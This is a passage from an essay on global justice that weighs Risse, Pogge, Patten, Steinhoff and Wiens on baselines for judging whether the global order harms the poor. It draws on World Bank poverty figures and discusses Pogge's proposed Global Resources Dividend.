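Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* (2005), argues that the past is the only usable baseline for judging the global order, and that the poor have gained enormously by that measure. The share of people living on less than the equivalent of $1 a day fell from about 75 percent in 1820 to slightly more than 20 percent around 2000. Between 1950 and 1999, life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years, and infant deaths worldwide fell from 156 to 54 per thousand births. Risse concludes that the order is "incompletely just" rather than fundamentally unjust.

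He admits that the result depends on which dates we compare and what we measure. Sub-Saharan Africa had made progress over 200 years but none over the previous twenty, and the number of extremely poor people had not changed for fifteen years, though their share of the population had fallen.

Risse rejects the comparison with a world without conquest because nobody can know what that world would have been like. Africans might have used their continent's resources to build prosperous states, or wars might have prevented this. We can estimate how Poland would have fared outside the European Union by looking at similar countries that did not join, but there is no second world without a global order to compare with ours. We also cannot assume that conquered regions would have done as well as Europe without conquest. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst has argued that Africa's geography made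 it hard for powerful states to emerge, which might have held back its economies even without colonisation.

This scepticism also weakens Risse's own conclusion. He argues that we can plausibly credit the global order with the improvement in life that occurred while it existed. That requires some idea of how the poor would have fared without the order, which he says nobody can know. He adds that medicine and food production advanced largely because of countries that shaped the order, but those countries might have made the same discoveries under different trade rules.

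Risse also criticises the comparison with a state of nature. Pogge had cited an estimate that 34,000 children under five die every day from hunger and preventable diseases, and challenged readers to imagine a state of nature that could match this. Risse answers that such a comparison can show only that things are not as they should be, not who is to blame. Another problem is that a world without property or industry would presumably hold far fewer people, so fewer children might die in it even if each child were much more likely to die.

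### A world without a past, and slavery in 1845

In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge welcomes Risse's doubts about the two counterfactual baselines. He argues that if nobody can know how the poor would have fared without conquest or in a state of nature, nobody can defend the present order by claiming that the poor would have been just as badly off in either case.

To show that the past is irrelevant too, Pogge imagines a world as unequal as ours whose inhabitants have just come into existence. The powerful impose rules that give them 80 percent of everything people produce. The poor need only 1 percent more for secure access to basic necessities, which would still leave the powerful with 79 percent. Pogge thinks the poor obviously have the stronger claim to this 1 percent. Anyone who disagrees about the real world must believe that its history either strengthens the claim of the rich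 or weakens that of the poor.

Nozick did believe something like this, since he thought people are entitled to a holding if it has the right kind of history. But he would struggle to defend today's distribution this way, because, as Pogge emphasises, conquest, slavery and colonial rule helped to produce it. Pogge needs only to deny that such a history gives the rich a better claim than they would have in a world without it, so he doesn't have to calculate how much harm each wrong did.

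Risse's appeal to progress is a different defence, and Pogge answers it by imagining someone who defends American slavery in 1845. This person says that slaves are a shrinking share of the population, they eat better than they used to, and owners whip them less often. Even if all this were true, it would not weaken the slaves' claim to freedom. Similarly, Pogge argues, a fall in poverty does not answer the complaint of people who are still poor and could have avoided poverty under different rules.

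Risse considered a similar objection about the segregation laws of the American South, known as Jim Crow. Black Americans may have been better off in 1950 than in 1850, but he did not think they should have been grateful. He thought their case differed from that of the global poor because they had an inferior status, an identifiable group was responsible for it, and everyone belonged to a single society. Pogge replies that politically influential people in rich countries are an identifiable group too, and that Risse himself describes the world as one continuous society. No law singles out the global poor as the laws of 1845 singled out black Americans, but Pogge doubts that this matters much. If anyone could fall into hereditary slavery by failing to repay a debt, slavery would still be unjust, even if the number of slaves were falling.

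The analogy is a good objection to the historical baseline, because people wronged by an order have a complaint even if it used to wrong them more. But we can't tell from it whether the global order wrongs the poor. In 1845, a slave would have been free if the law had stopped treating people as property, and several American states had already abolished slavery. It is much less clear which rules rich countries would have to change to end severe poverty, and we can't observe a comparable world where those rules have changed.

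### How many people are poor?

Pogge also disputed how much progress there had been. He reported that 2,497 million people lived on less than $2 a day in 1987 and 2,505 million in 2004. Because the world's population grew, the share of people this poor fell from 50 to 39 percent. Risse thinks the share matters more than the number, but Pogge replies that a smaller share is no comfort to those who remain poor.

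The World Bank, which produced these figures, now uses different poverty lines. It bases its main line on the national poverty lines of very poor countries and adjusts for what a dollar can buy in each place. This line was $1 a day in 1990 and $2.15 by 2022, and the Bank raised it to $3.00 in June 2025. The World Bank (2025) says it raised the line because it had new data on prices and on the cost of basic food, clothing and shelter, and that its method had not changed. According to Our World in Data, the revision added 125 million people to the count of the extremely poor, although the world had not become poorer.

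Pogge's $2 line was about twice the extreme poverty line at the time, so today's $3.00 line is not its equivalent. Twice $3.00 is $6.00, which lies between the Bank's two higher lines of $4.20 and $8.30.

| Line per day | Year | People below the line | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, at older prices | 1987 | 2,497 million | 50% |
| $2, at older prices | 2004 | 2,505 million | 39% |
| $3.00 | 1950 | about 1,500 million | 60% |
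| $3.00 | 1990 | about 2,300 million | over 40% |
| $3.00 | 2026 | 811 million | 10% |
| $8.30 | 2026 | 3,700 million | 45% |

The 1950 figures come from the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* and are rough, because few countries had surveys then. The 1990 number follows from Nukta's report that the number of people in extreme poverty fell by more than 1.5 billion over 35 years, to 808 million. The 2026 figures are from the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The latest year with enough survey data is 2024, when 824 million people were extremely poor, according to the World Bank (2026).

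At the $3.00 line, Risse's optimism looks better founded than it did in 2005, since both the number and the share of poor people have fallen greatly. At higher lines, the number has changed much less, as Pogge said. IISD, a research institute, reports that about 3.5 billion people lived below the Bank's former $6.85 line in 2024, almost the same number as in the 1990s.

Progress has also stalled. The share of people in extreme poverty is the same as in 2019, and the Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor if the share had kept falling as fast as it did between 2000 and 2013. But that pace may have been impossible to sustain, so it does not follow that anyone has harmed those 243 million people. The number of people in extreme poverty in China fell from about a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015, which could happen only once. China's success is also ambiguous evidence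 about the global order. The country sold huge quantities of goods under the order's trade rules, but its government also changed its own policies.

Pogge could welcome the good news as evidence for step 3, since he argued that poverty becomes easier to avoid as the world gets richer. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that global consumption has risen by 70 percent since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. We should be careful with this contrast, because anyone whose consumption rises above $3.00 no longer counts as extremely poor. But it suggests that a smaller share of the world's income would now lift everyone above the line, if the money reached them.

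### Patten's dilemma

If a minimally just order is the right baseline, we need to know what makes an order minimally just. Patten argues that Pogge can define this either by fair rules or by good outcomes, and that neither definition supports Pogge's conclusion.

Fair rules might mean equal tariffs, no farm subsidies and no privileges for dictators. Suppose 18 million people a year die from poverty-related causes, and only 2 million would die under fair rules. Then the present rules cause 16 million deaths a year. Patten thinks even a libertarian would find it hard to deny that this is harm, since rich countries used their bargaining power to get these rules and could foresee the results.

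Patten made up these numbers to show what Pogge would need, and he does not believe that fair rules could save so many people. Under fair rules, poor countries would still have corrupt officials and governments that neglect the poor, as some rich democracies do even though the trade rules favour those democracies. Expecting better international rules to remove nearly all poverty would be the opposite mistake to explanatory nationalism, and Patten calls it *explanatory cosmopolitanism*.

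If Pogge instead defines a just order by its outcomes, the order's rules must ensure that nobody avoidably lacks basic necessities. The table adds a less optimistic estimate of what fair rules would achieve. It assumes, as Pogge does, that some feasible order would prevent these deaths and, for simplicity, that this order would prevent all of them.

| Baseline | Deaths a year in the baseline | Deaths a year that count as harm |
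|---|---|---|
| Fair rules, if they would prevent most deaths | 2 million | 16 million |
| Fair rules, if domestic causes matter more | 12 million | 6 million |
| Nobody avoidably lacks necessities | 0 | 18 million |

In the middle row, 12 million people would still die each year even if rich countries stopped harming anyone. If Pogge holds that the rich have only weak duties to people they have not harmed, he has to accept that the rich may leave most of these people to die. If he thinks the rich have a strong duty to help them anyway, he no longer needs to show that the rich harmed anyone.

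The World Bank's data give some support to the middle row. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, identifies 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 percent by 2050. All but 10 suffer from armed conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. But Pogge thinks international rules help cause such problems, for instance by letting whoever seizes power sell their country's oil. Risse doubts that abolishing this resource privilege would make much difference, because people oppressed one another long before there was a global order to encourage it. The list of countries cannot settle the disagreement, since it doesn't show how much conflict and corruption there would be under other rules.

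In the bottom row, every death counts as harm, but Patten thinks this definition of harm is too broad. He imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade on equal terms with no tariffs. Everyone in Rich lives comfortably, while some people in Poor lack necessities. If the rules let only Poor impose tariffs on the other's goods, nobody in Poor would lack necessities. On the outcome baseline, Rich is therefore harming people in Poor by insisting on equal terms.

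Now suppose that wealthy citizens of Poor could also solve the problem through domestic reforms, but refuse. It seems unfair to accuse Rich of harm just because those citizens have neglected their duty. Pogge has a possible answer in an example that Steinhoff quotes. Two factories release chemicals into a river, and each chemical does little damage alone, but together they cause a disaster downstream. Pogge holds each owner responsible for all the harm that would not have occurred if that owner alone had stopped, so neither can use the other as an excuse. Similarly, both Rich and the elite of Poor might be responsible for the poverty that either could have prevented. But each factory puts something harmful into the river, and Patten and Pogge disagree about whether Rich does anything comparable by trading on equal terms.

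Patten concludes that the outcome baseline only relabels a duty to help as a duty not to harm. Whenever someone is badly off and we could create an institution to help them, we could describe our failure to create it as imposing a harmful order. Libertarians who reject a duty to help have no reason to accept it when it is called a duty not to harm.

Daskal agrees that Pogge's wording hides an important distinction, but thinks part of Pogge's argument survives. If it is worse to kill than to fail to rescue, it is also worse to take part in institutions that kill than in institutions that fail to rescue. Pogge must therefore show that the global order *generates* poverty, not just that it fails to prevent it. Buying stolen oil from a dictator who then spends the money on weapons plausibly generates poverty. The lack of a worldwide tax to support the poor looks more like a failure to benefit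 them.

Patten also notices that part of Pogge's theory may be circular. In his book, Pogge holds that the justice of an order depends partly on whether it causes hardship or merely allows it. But if we have to know what a just order would be like before we can say what the present one causes, we can't define justice by what an order causes. Pogge can avoid the circle by defining justice without mentioning harm, as Daskal says he does in later work. He would then judge an order by whether people's human rights go avoidably unfulfilled, whatever the cause, which raises Patten's worry about relabelling again.

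### Are citizens responsible too?

Pogge accuses the citizens of rich countries, as well as their governments, of harming the poor. Steinhoff argues that even if the governments are harming the poor, it does not follow that their citizens are. If my government murdered me, it would be absurd to say that I bore primary responsibility for my own murder. Nor can I break every duty that my government breaks. For instance, it might be wrong for my government to veto a United Nations Security Council resolution supporting an oppressed people, but I have no veto.

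Pogge thinks citizens help uphold the global order by working and paying taxes. Steinhoff answers with a story about a town run by a strongwoman called Angela. She jails people who don't pay her taxes, but also provides schools and health care. The townspeople foresee that she will use some of the money to hire 100 helpers to push a rock onto a boarding house full of poor people, and she does. Seventy helpers would have been enough, so no single helper made a difference. Steinhoff thinks that all the helpers are still guilty of killing, but that the taxpayers are not.

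Unlike Angela's taxpayers, citizens of a democracy can vote for other leaders, so Pogge argues that politicians use powers that citizens have delegated to them. Steinhoff rejects this too. Pogge's argument does seem too simple for someone who voted and campaigned against the farm subsidies, though it is more plausible for someone who supported them.

Another difficulty is what individuals could do instead. Someone who left the economy to live in the woods would buy fewer goods from poor countries, which might make things worse. Pogge recommends staying and working for reform, which he thinks can make up for one's contribution to the harm. Steinhoff objects that making up for a harm is not the same as avoiding it. Someone who joins a plot to kill a person has still joined it, even if he also hires bodyguards for the victim.

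Steinhoff also finds an inconsistency in Pogge's views on terrorism. Pogge calls most victims of the 2001 World Trade Center attack innocent, meaning that they had done nothing to justify attacking them with lethal force. But they worked and paid taxes in a rich country, so on his account they took part in an enormous crime against humanity. Pogge could reply that their contributions were too small to justify any violence against them and created only a duty to support reform. This reply is reasonable, but it makes his charge against ordinary citizens much milder than his language suggests.

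None of this clears the governments of blame. A finance minister who defends subsidies in trade negotiations is more like Angela than like her taxpayers. But even she can deny harming anyone if no feasible rules would have been better.

### Does Pogge commit the nirvana fallacy?

Pogge's baseline includes only what is reasonably possible, so by definition it avoids the nirvana fallacy. He doesn't blame the global order for droughts that no rules could prevent, or for poverty that would remain under every feasible alternative. But he still has to show that a better alternative is feasible. Otherwise he makes the error that Demsetz called "the grass is always greener".

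Pogge's best-known proposal is a *Global Resources Dividend*, under which governments would keep control of their natural resources but pay a small part of the value into a fund for the global poor. A charge of $3 on every barrel of oil would raise about $90 billion a year and add about 7 cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. When Wiens (2012) discussed the proposal in *Demands of Justice, Feasible Alternatives, and the Need for Causal Analysis*, $90 billion was 0.14 percent of the world's output. That is about a seventh of the 1 percent in Pogge's imaginary world, but he would also charge for other resources and pollutants.

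Wiens accepts that such a world is possible but denies that Pogge has shown it to be feasible. Countries would first have to agree on the terms. Oil exporters would worry about lower demand and importers about higher prices, while poor countries would want help with their own fuel bills. The political scientist James Fearon has pointed out that reliable enforcement can make a treaty harder to agree on, because countries that expect to be bound for decades have more reason to hold out for better terms. Pogge replies that the dividend would serve everyone's long-term interest in peace and stability. But politicians often care more about the next election, and taxes on carbon and currency trading have met strong resistance although the same argument applies to them.

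If unwillingness made a reform infeasible, however, countries could escape any duty by refusing to carry it out. Wiens avoids this by assuming that whoever has the duty is willing to act, while treating the resistance of others as a real obstacle. Whether a reform counts as feasible then depends on whom we accuse. If we accuse all rich countries together, their refusal to pay is no excuse, although they would still need the cooperation of oil exporters outside the group. If we accuse one small country, all the others' refusal counts as an obstacle, so it may have had no feasible way to create the dividend. It could still have a duty to help make the dividend feasible.

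A reform must also work once countries have adopted it. Wiens argues that to show that it would, we need to know what keeps people poor now and how the reform would change it. Pogge himself cites Nigeria to show that oil money can enrich a country while making most of its people poorer. A dividend paid to a corrupt government might do the same. If it went directly to poor people, somebody would have to find them, pay them and stop officials from taking the money. Ignoring these costs would be what Demsetz called the fallacy of the free lunch.

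Wiens objects that Pogge's argument lacks an essential part. He does not claim that the dividend is infeasible or that rich countries have no duty to change the rules, and he notes that Pogge has made other proposals that deserve consideration. When critics say that the dividend is unrealistic, Pogge replies that the present order is still unjust. Wiens finds this hard to reconcile with Pogge's own view that an order is unjust if it leaves people in poverty that a *feasible* change would avoid.

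Some reforms don't need other countries' agreement. A large rich country could abolish its cotton subsidies on its own. If this raised the cotton farmer's earnings from 5 to 8, the country could not defend the subsidies by pointing out that she used to earn 4, or that nobody knows how she would have fared without colonialism. But other people might lose, such as poor weavers who buy cheap cotton, so we would need to estimate the effect on them too. The method Risse suggests for Poland could help. We could compare poor countries that have gained better access to rich markets with similar countries that have not. This would tell us more about how many people the present rules keep poor than any comparison with 1820 or a state of nature.
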